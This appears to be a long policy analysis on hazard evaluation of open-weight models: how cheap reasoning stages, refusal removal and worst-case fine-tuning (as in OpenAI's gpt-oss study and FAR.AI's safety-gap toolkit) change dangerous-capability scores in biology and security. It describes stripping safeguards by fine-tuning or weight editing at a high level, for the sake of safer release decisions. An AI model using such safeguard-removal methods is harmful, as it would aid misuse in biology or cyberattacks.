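A model's factual knowledge is separate from its ability to reason at length, and which test is most useful depends on both.

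| | No reasoning stage yet | Already trained to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing | Ask factual questions without documents, then with them. Measure how quickly a trial fine-tune on text from the field raises the score. | Run troubleshooting tests with documents and search, because the model may be able to use what it finds. |
| Facts present | Add a trial reasoning stage, then run troubleshooting tests. | Run troubleshooting tests with refusals removed. If the model scores near the threshold, study whether it helps people in practice. |

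The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* belong in the top left cell. Testing only the base model is most likely to mislead a developer in the bottom left cell, where an outsider needs to add only a cheap reasoning stage.

To choose the row, the evaluator has to distinguish missing knowledge from unexpressed knowledge by removing refusals, giving the model a few solved examples, sampling many answers and measuring the probability it assigns to the correct one. If the model stays at chance on all of these tests, the fact is probably missing. A trial fine-tune on unrelated text is a useful further check, because it exposed hidden knowledge in the circuit-broken models.

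Many models will fall between the rows, as Anthropic's filtered model did. Such a model may know the textbook facts of a field but not the details that matter when a procedure fails. The evaluator then needs separate results for each topic, since an average could hide good knowledge of the most dangerous one. The document test also matters for every model in the top row, because if a model fails without documents but succeeds with them, its lack of knowledge only limits users who can't get those documents.

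### Computer security

Filtering works best when harmful knowledge is confined to a small, recognizable part of the training text. Even medicine overlaps with biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general questions. Harmful and useful knowledge probably overlap much more in computer security, because programmers have to understand how someone could exploit a flaw in order to fix it.

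Moonshot tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking security-related data out of its training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor.

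One likely reason is that the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so much of its security knowledge was probably already in K3's weights. Moonshot also gave it far more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of other kinds of task. Better general coding and persistence on long tasks would help with security even if none of the training tasks involved an attack.

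Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security knowledge as an unsolved problem. Anthropic raises the same concern about filtering and about GRAM, its experimental method for controlling access to skills that can do both good and harm. Some of these skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. O'Brien is less pessimistic in one of his posts. He thinks it may be difficult to remove offensive knowledge without harming ordinary programming ability, but he once thought the same about biology.

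Security also differs from biology in how easily a model can find out what it doesn't know. A program usually runs in seconds and returns an error message if it fails, so a reasoning model with access to a computer can test a guess and learn from the result. A laboratory experiment may take a week and need a person to run it. A low score on security facts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low score on biology facts. For an open model that already codes well, an evaluator should start from the bottom row of the table and test what the model can do with tools and a reasoning stage.

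## Evaluations that modify the model first

In a worst-case evaluation, testers first modify a model as a capable and malicious outsider might, then test it. For open-weight models, this gives a better estimate of the real danger than testing the unmodified model, because an attacker can make the same changes. OpenAI ran the best-documented example in summer 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss.

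### Three conditions for one model

Evaluators can test the same weights in three conditions:

- The released model, with its weights unchanged. The score depends on willingness as well as ability, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.
- The model with refusals removed. The testers first get it to answer everything, so the score shows more of what it could already do.
- The model after added capability training. The testers also train it in the dangerous field, often with tools such as a web browser, which can raise the ability itself.

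A model's scores before and after modification can differ widely. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about biological threats, on which experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, so its score was no evidence about what it knew. The modified version scored higher than the experts.

Adding a stage of reasoning training falls under the third condition, even if every training example is a mathematics problem. An evaluator who only removes refusals from an instruct model has tested the worst case in which outsiders add no skill to the model.

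### OpenAI's imagined outsider

Wallace and colleagues first chose to imitate an outsider with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in a dangerous field, and a computing budget of millions of dollars. This outsider could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on a published one.

At the November 2026 rental price, a million dollars buys about 339,000 H100-hours, roughly 49,000 times as much as s1's final run used. It is also 16% of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives for training the larger gpt-oss model, the one in the study. The team also used OpenAI's reinforcement learning software, which outsiders don't have. The imagined attacker is therefore far better equipped than most people who add a cheap reasoning stage.

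The team modified the model in two ways. First, further training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering the model's score on GPQA. The team then trained one version for biology, with practice in using a web browser, and another for computer security, with practice on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

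OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed its reasoning model o3 below this threshold and had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as above it. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was also below the threshold.

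The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, to find out whether the release would add anything to what people could already download. The team did not give those three models the extra training.

### Results in biology

The modified model improved substantially on many biology tests. Most of the gain came from ending refusals and adding the browser. The table compares the results on OpenAI's four main tests with human experts' scores, in percent.

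| Test | Expert reference | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | about 20 | above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 42 (median), 54 (80th percentile) | below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 (80th percentile) | below |

The 80th percentile is the score that four fifths of the experts did not exceed. The consensus score is the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

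The model's weak point was debugging laboratory protocols. The team noticed this early and gave it extra training in finding errors, but it still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. Taking the most common answer from many independent copies of the model did not help either.

The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three. In OpenAI's model card, o3 instead leads on the tacit knowledge test, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The first comparison used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's used the released one, which could explain such a small difference. On four further tests by SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

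The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but seldom by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, but gpt-oss had that lead before the modification. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

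OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that leaving the other models unmodified understates what those models could do at worst. For OpenAI's release decision, this errs on the side of caution, because if a rival without the special training already matches gpt-oss with it, the same training would probably put the rival further ahead. But the study doesn't show how dangerous R1 or Kimi K2 could become, because their scores are not worst-case estimates.

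The comparison also measures marginal risk, which can look small at every release while total risk keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

### Results in computer security

Extra training made little difference to cybersecurity performance. The modified model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the modified model was still 3 points behind o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where they had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored 0% without hints.

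The two changes that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding a browser, helped little in the security tests. The original gpt-oss never refused there. The modified version didn't try to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

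The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a more advanced internal model, a precursor of o3. This form of distillation did not improve the scores. None of the additional methods raised the scores by more than 4 points.

Repeated attempts were more promising. To estimate how many it would take, the team fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

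where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller $\alpha$ means that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less. With invented values of 0.07 for $p$ and 0.5 for $\alpha$, for example, reaching 75% takes about 365 attempts, compared with about 19 if they were independent. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws might be able to afford that many, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

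These results have become outdated faster than the biology results. In August 2025, OpenAI judged its best released models to be well below its cybersecurity threshold. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts that by April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. An outsider who trains gpt-oss today can also use much stronger open teacher models than existed when OpenAI ran its tests. The 2025 worst-case estimate for gpt-oss may therefore now be too low, even though the published weights have not changed.

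### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before release. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, although it reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions. It could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Despite these limits, the review led OpenAI to add training material closer to ProtocolQA and to rerun every model on a corrected version of that test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance.

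METR had concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI's case that its models were below the threshold therefore seemed to depend heavily on their weakness at debugging protocols. This matters for judging base models because nobody has published results showing how much a cheap reasoning stage improves that skill.

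METR also asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology internally in advance, but did not reveal them. Readers can see that the modified model scored below the experts on two tests, but not what scores would have led OpenAI to withhold the weights.

A footnote in METR's review describes a case the study left out: a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and then publish the improved weights, which anyone could develop further. OpenAI's threat model excludes this case if the start-up has more resources than the imagined attacker. Cisco's security model, built on Meta's weights, came about in a similar way. An attacker who starts from such a model benefits from the company's spending as well as his own.

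### What the study implies for base models

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss with extensive reinforcement learning before the study began, using methods similar to those for o3. At its highest reasoning setting, the released model scored 95.8% on AIME 2024, so further training could have added at most 4.2 points to that score. Because of this earlier training, Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic changes in general ability.

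A model without a reasoning stage can improve much more. s1's score on the same test rose from 26.7% to 56.7% after training that cost about as much as a restaurant meal. Suppose that, on a troubleshooting test, a first reasoning stage adds 15 points and specialized training afterwards adds 3. A study that starts from a finished reasoning model would measure only the 3-point gain. An evaluator who applied that figure to a base model would underestimate the possible gain by 15 points.

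The failed attempt at distillation doesn't carry over to base models either. OpenAI had already trained the model with similar methods, so it had little to learn from the examples, which came from a precursor of o3. A model without that training can learn much more from such examples, as DeepSeek's distilled models showed.

The gpt-oss model card gives a rough idea of how the benefit of longer reasoning varies by subject. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the model gained 39.5 points on AIME 2024 (from 56.3% to 95.8%) but only 13 on GPQA Diamond (from 67.1% to 80.1%). This suggests that gains in contest mathematics overstate the gains to expect in science. Both settings use the same trained model, so the comparison doesn't measure what the reasoning stage itself added.

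The study is more useful as a rough upper limit. The modified gpt-oss had expensive reasoning training, specialized training and a browser, and it was still worse than experts at debugging protocols. A base model with similar knowledge, given $20 of reasoning training by an outsider in August 2025, would very probably have done no better than the modified gpt-oss. The limit doesn't apply to base models with more knowledge, or to training with the stronger teacher models that have appeared since.

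OpenAI could have measured the missing quantity by running the same tests on gpt-oss as it was before its reasoning training. Developers who publish both a base model and a reasoning model can do this too, since they have both sets of weights.

### How the gap grows with model size

A cheaper kind of evaluation modifies the model only by removing its refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, published software for this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and used it to compare models of different sizes.

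They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate those capabilities, $E$, by multiplying two rates:

$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{gap} = E_{\text{without safeguards}} - E_{\text{with safeguards}}$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the set of harmless multiple-choice questions that O'Brien and colleagues also used, and $c$ is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The score is zero if the model refuses all of these requests, however high its accuracy, or if it answers them all but has no relevant knowledge.

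The main case study covered five Llama 3 instruct models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards answered up to 95%. At the ends of these ranges, removing safeguards would raise the largest model's score by 0.77 (from 0.04 to 0.81) and the smallest model's by 0.49 (from 0.03 to 0.52).

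In this example the gap grows only because larger models know more. The true growth may be steeper than the formula implies, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions. Most of the smallest model's 55% could therefore be guesswork, which is much less likely for the largest model's 85%.

The released models' scores stayed low at most sizes, so a developer who tested only those models would have seen almost no increase in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Five Qwen2.5 instruct models showed the same pattern. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and that their product is only a proxy. For example, a model might be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones that stand in for them.

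The choice of method also affects the result, because a crude method may damage the model and lead the tester to underestimate it. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another method, which edits the weights without any training, caused almost no loss.

Removing the safeguards did not noticeably change accuracy on WMDP. The toolkit therefore measures ability that refusals had hidden, and leaves out anything an outsider might add. Dombrowski and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point for s1, Sky-T1 and LIMO, without its safeguards, but they did not add reasoning training. Someone could run the same tests on s1 at little cost because its weights are public. A test of troubleshooting would be more informative than WMDP, which mostly measures knowledge.

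### What developers report

Few developers have published tests of modified models. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three of the largest had disclosed by mid-2025. Meta reported that it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not how or with what results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short safety evaluation on subjects such as fraud and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

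*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found similar differences. Meta had a safety framework but had published no assessment of its newest open models against it. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type. The report notes that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

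Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight release besides gpt-oss for which the developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests beforehand. At least one later release partly changes this. Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests, then tested those versions on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and security tasks. It concluded that they gave no new help with such tasks and were comparable to existing open models. FAR.AI also tested Inkling in the same fields before release.

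Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities but describes only the removal of refusals. It mentions no training to make the models better at biology or hacking, and it reports no scores. The study is therefore a weaker test than OpenAI's, but stronger than testing only the released model.

For some models, removing refusals would hardly change the result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive security or dual-use biology tasks. An ordinary test of such a model already shows what it can do without refusals, so the remaining uncertainty is what further training could add.

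Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for ability that simple modifications could bring out but default tests miss. They give s1 as an example and say that these overhangs are poorly understood in open-weight models. They are hard to study partly because a fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and many other settings, and a safeguard that survives one version may fail against another. Testing every combination would be infeasible, and nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely skip. Casper and colleagues also warn that, without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well only in the evaluation.

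### Assumptions in published frameworks

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI makes the most demanding assumption. It tells evaluators to judge an open model by what an outsider with resources comparable to a developer's could extract from it through fine-tuning, and to track "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". OpenAI assumed an attacker with fewer resources. The framework treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release, and gives full approval only if the risk is acceptable both for the model itself and for the modified versions that may follow.

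This wording is broad enough to cover a cheap reasoning stage, since anyone with a developer's resources could easily add one. A later passage makes this less certain, because it requires only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation, for models well below the frontier. A base model might qualify for these on its released score even if a reasoning stage would lift it much closer to the frontier. To be consistent, a developer would have to estimate the modified model's ability before deciding whether the lighter measures apply.

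Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest models after any material change in training data, post-training methods, tools or form of release. This clearly covers the developer's own changes. If it also covers methods that outsiders invent, a cheaper way of adding reasoning would be a reason to retest models that are already public. The developer could no longer withdraw those models, but could warn users and take the results into account for the next release.

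They describe tests with modified models as giving a tighter upper bound on what outsiders could extract, but strictly speaking, such tests raise the lower bound. If the testers' version scores 40%, an outsider with the same resources can reach at least 40%, but somebody with better data might reach 50%. OpenAI likewise calls its security results likely lower bounds. This is one reason to set the threshold for open models below the level that would be dangerous, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

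OpenAI's own standard is narrower. Its model card states that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Adding a reasoning stage is certainly feasible, but a reader could take "malicious" to exclude the researchers and companies who have published most of the known examples, even though an attacker can download their work. Wallace and colleagues avoid this reading by noting that training for harmless purposes can also produce dangerous skill as a by-product.

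Thinking Machines asks what harmful tasks a model can complete, how accessible the model is and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. It also considered whether being able to customize Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use. In asking these questions, the company assumes that safeguards will fail, but it doesn't commit to adding skills to a model before testing it. It describes its approach as a high-level framework and plans to publish more detailed rules.

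Two more general documents don't specify which modifications to test. Bengio and colleagues write that developers should test open models with the methods used for closed ones and then test further, because bad actors can fine-tune open models and remove their protections. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, it encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. In the United States, Özcan and colleagues found only voluntary guidance in July 2025, a general risk management framework from the standards agency NIST.

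Thinking Machines also suggests offering hosted fine-tuning before publishing the weights. Customers could then train the model on their own data while the company monitors their use and can cut them off. The company earns money from such a service, so the proposal suits its business. The developer could also learn how much skill real outsiders add to the model before committing to release the weights.

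## Should evaluators assume that outsiders will add the reasoning stage?

Published frameworks leave open whether a developer should add reasoning training to a base or instruct model before testing it for hazards. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Outsiders can add a reasoning stage to published weights. Several independent teams have done it, so this premise is secure.
2. The outsiders who matter can afford it. The evidence is strong for models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but for much larger ones the price depends on access to hosted training.
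3. The added skill draws on what the weights already contain. This is well supported for short runs of reinforcement learning and plausible for small sets of traces, but a large set from a strong teacher also adds new skill.
4. The gain extends to hazardous tasks. This is the weakest premise, because nobody has published a before-and-after comparison on laboratory troubleshooting.
5. Somebody will add the stage, and the developer can't take the weights back. The second half is certain, while the first is very likely for popular models and doubtful for obscure ones.

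If all five hold, the ability that matters for the release decision is the one the model has after the reasoning stage.

The premise that some of the skill comes from the base model's weights connects the danger to this particular release. If all the skill came from the teacher's traces, an outsider could train any similar model on them, and withholding this one would achieve little.

The assumption that someone will add reasoning to a model becomes more plausible the longer its weights are available. At a hypothetical 5% chance each month, the chance over two years is 71%. Outsiders also concentrate on a few models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), public repositories host millions of models, and a substantial share are modified versions of a relatively small number of base releases.

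An evaluator can assume that outsiders will add a reasoning stage without assuming that it makes the model dangerous, because a trial run can show how much the score changes. The lack of evidence on hazardous tasks is a reason to run that trial.

### Does a new base model add anything?

Someone who wants a reasoning model for a harmful purpose can already download one. If that model is as good as anything they could make by adding a reasoning stage to a new base model, the new release gives them nothing extra, however much the stage would improve the base model.

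*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this way of thinking into a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. An assessor identifies the threat and who is behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The assessor then judges how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

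They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, but models have improved so much at this since early 2024 that the judgment is out of date. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. That harm depended on outsiders fine-tuning open models to depict particular people. Non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models. Evaluators can therefore assess marginal risk while assuming that outsiders will modify a model.

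In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not mandate restrictions on them. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or less capable AI, and greater than the risk from open models already available. The risk from a new base model fails the last condition if, after extra training, the model would only match an existing open reasoning model. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness in marginal terms.

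In late 2026 this objection settles many cases. A new 8-billion-parameter base model would have to improve enormously to outperform Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, reasoning models that anyone can already download. The objection is much less convincing for a base model close in capability to the best open-weight models.

One reply is that small steps add up. Suppose evaluators approve any model that scores at most 3 points above the best open model. If the best score starts at 30, seven releases can raise it to 51 without anyone breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to make open releases depend on comparison with earlier ones. NTIA warns that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

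An assessment's baseline determines whether it shows this growth. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a moving one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The moving baseline shows how much risk one release adds, while the fixed one shows how far total risk has risen. Its review found that developers' policies don't consistently state which baseline they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

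*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, makes a blunter criticism, using the example of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Over a year that is an 11% chance, and a second laboratory like it would raise the total to 21%, so the first's existence would not justify opening the second. The comparison works well for accidents but less well for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who already has one capable model may gain nothing from another that is equally capable.

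Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine when a second model really does add nothing to misuse. They were writing about companies that might weaken their safeguards because a rival's are weaker, but their three conditions also apply to the release of weights:

- Attackers know about the rival model. If they know only the new one, its release helps them.
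- Attackers can switch to the rival easily. A rival that needs 19 processors is no substitute for a new model that runs on one.
- The two models are no more useful together than apart. This may fail if one knows more biology and the other writes better code.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The comparison also has to give both models the further training that an outsider might. Wallace and colleagues understated gpt-oss's open-weight rivals by leaving them unmodified. With a base model, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and understate the new model. An evaluator who compares a base model without reasoning training to a finished reasoning model will almost always conclude that the base model adds no risk. So unless the rival is clearly far ahead, even an evaluator who cares only about marginal risk needs to test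 the new model with a reasoning stage.

### Hazard and blame

The law and customary practice don't settle who is responsible when an outsider makes a harmless model dangerous, though its developer might argue that the outsider is. Kapoor and colleagues find that the division of responsibility between the developer and the user of an open model is unclear, and Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question. Tse and colleagues do cite a rule in the European Union's Code of Practice under which someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under this rule, an outsider who adds a powerful reasoning stage could take on a developer's duties.

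A hazard evaluation is a forecast of what will happen if the developer publishes the weights, and that forecast doesn't depend on who would be at fault for any harm. An engineer deciding how much weight a bridge must bear allows for overloaded trucks, even though overloading is illegal. The developer is also the only party who can prevent the release, and an outsider who intends harm will not run a safety test first.

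A party can still be to blame for a harm when others contributed to it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at its mine, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. A base-model developer is further removed from the harm than a mining company that exposed its own workers, so the analogy shows only that "it would have happened anyway" is an unreliable defense.

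Responsibility does matter in deciding who should pay for which test. A company that publishes a reasoning version of someone else's base model knows best what it added, and could reasonably pay to test the result. That would help with well-meaning modifiers, but the base model's developer would still have to consider the others.

### Where the assumptions should stop

If evaluators assume a reasoning stage, they could also assume a web browser, software that lets the model work as an agent, training in the hazardous field, and teacher models that don't exist yet. All of these are feasible. An evaluator who adds every one of them will judge each base model by the best system anyone could imagine building from it, and may never approve a release.

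The objection is right that a reasoning stage has no special status. If evaluators go by cost, they should first assume that outsiders will add a search tool, because that may need no training at all. It is therefore odd to assume that outsiders will add reasoning but not search.

An evaluator could still draw a line by including a modification only if its method is public, it costs less than a stated amount, and outsiders can carry it out on the day of the test. A $1,000 limit would include removing refusals, adding a search tool and training on a small set of traces. It would exclude a million-dollar program of specialized reinforcement learning, which belongs in a worst-case evaluation. Teacher models that don't exist yet would also be excluded because nobody can test with them, so the evaluator would have to allow for them with a safety margin or a later retest.

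Any limit on how much evaluators assume outsiders will spend is partly arbitrary, including the limit of zero they set by testing the model exactly as released. Public records show that outsiders spend more than that.

The gains from combining methods are also limited, because two methods may fix the same weakness, and using both then helps little more than using one. Davidson and colleagues recommend studying which skills each kind of improvement affects and how general the gains become when outsiders combine several. Until someone does this for hazardous tasks, adding up separately measured gains will probably overstate the total.

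### False alarms and small developers

Any rule stricter than testing the model as released will sometimes block a harmless release. Suppose that 5 of 100 base models would be dangerous after modification, and that a test flags 4 of them and 10 of the 95 harmless ones. Then 10 of the 14 flagged models are false alarms, even though the test classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly.

Such mistakes sacrifice benefits of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues list several, including research that needs direct access to a model, competition between suppliers, and uses in which sensitive data must stay on site. They also caution that their method can't determine whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh these benefits against the risk.

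A flagged model doesn't have to stay closed, however. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models in the middle band of risk. They describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it widened access, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. If a developer can release a model this way, a false alarm may delay the release by months instead of preventing it. A university group that can't host a model for others has fewer options.

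Expense is a weak objection to requiring developers to add a small-scale reasoning stage before testing, because the stage costs less than 1,000 dollars in computing time. The developer also needs access to confidential test questions and staff who can interpret the answers, but any serious hazard evaluation requires these. Expense is a strong objection to requiring an evaluation modeled on an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which few small developers could afford.

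*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that researchers document how much information each evaluation provides and how much burden it imposes. A regulator choosing between two equally effective evaluations would then require the less burdensome one. By that standard, adding the reasoning stage is worth the burden only for a base model whose score could plausibly cross the threshold.

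### Few outsiders seek harm

Most people who add reasoning to a model want it to solve mathematics problems or write code. Evaluators who forecast harm based only on what outsiders could do would ignore how few outsiders want to cause harm.

Some outsiders do modify open models for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also refers to numerous open models that people have fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. However, these are not cases of people adding reasoning skill for biological or computer attacks.

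The person who misuses a reasoning model also needn't be the one who trained it. If three million people had access to the model and one in a million wanted to cause serious harm, that would be three people. Three may be too many if one success could kill many people, but would hardly matter for petty fraud.

Intent therefore belongs in the estimate of risk, which also depends on how many people would try, what else they need and how bad the result would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes developers for using capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, because this often neglects outside factors such as who the likely attackers are. Evaluators can address this by estimating those factors openly. Reporting a lower capability because few people would misuse it would mix capability with risk and make both estimates harder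 to check.

### Five rules for testing

These arguments lead to different rules for what an evaluator should measure. The costs in the table cover computing and staff but not creating the hazard tests.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test as released | Skill the model already shows | Anything outsiders add | Lowest |
| Test after a standard cheap reasoning stage | Skill that inexpensive public methods bring out | Specialized training, better teachers | Under 1,000 dollars of computing, plus staff time |
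| Test the worst case | Most of what a well-funded attacker could achieve | Methods the testers lack or don't think of | Up to millions of dollars, plus specialists |
| Test as released and add a safety margin | Any gain smaller than the margin, whatever its source | Unusually large gains | Little testing, but more false alarms |
| Compare with what is already available | Releases that go beyond existing models | Gradual growth in total risk | Tests of rival models, modified in the same way |

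Testing a model as released is reasonable for a finished reasoning model with few refusals, since outsiders have less to add. It is least informative for a base model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer evaluates the original model while people use its derivatives, which differ more from the original with each generation of changes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing an open model's worst risks requires testing it after malicious fine-tuning. For a base model, that fine-tuning should include a reasoning stage followed by specialized training, because evaluators who start the specialized training from a weak reasoner could underestimate those risks.

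Of the five, only a safety margin makes some allowance for methods nobody has invented yet. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Code of Practice asks for a margin that covers improvements made after the assessment, weak elicitation during it, and people getting around safeguards. They find that developers often leave such margins out.

A developer that includes a safety margin may not explain how large it is or why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements. The framework mentioned a safety buffer but not the enhancements or forecasts it was based on. The review adds that enhancements scale better in reasoning models, because users can often improve an answer by spending more computation on it. A margin based on studies of models without reasoning may therefore be too small.

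### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer withholds the weights of any model that scores 50 or more on a troubleshooting test, and its base model scores 30. Experience with other models suggests a 25% chance that a cheap reasoning stage will add 8 points, a 50% chance that it will add 15, and a 25% chance that it will add 22. The final score would then be 38, 45 or 52, so the stage has a 25% chance of taking the model over the threshold. A rival's open reasoning model scores 45 as released.

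In the developer's trial, the reasoning stage adds 15 points. Specialized training and a browser add another 12, and the same treatment raises the rival from 45 to 55. The developer's safety margin is 15 points, the average expected gain from the stage. If the developer decides by comparison with what is available, it accepts an increase of up to 5 points.

| Rule | Result | Decision | Fact that would change it |
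|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 30 | Publish | A base score of 50 or more |
| Standard reasoning stage | 30 + 15 = 45 | Publish | A gain of 20 or more from the stage |
| Worst case | 45 + 12 = 57 | Withhold | A gain of less than 5 from specialized training and the browser |
| Safety margin | 30 + 15 = 45 | Publish | Evidence that justifies a margin of 20 or more |
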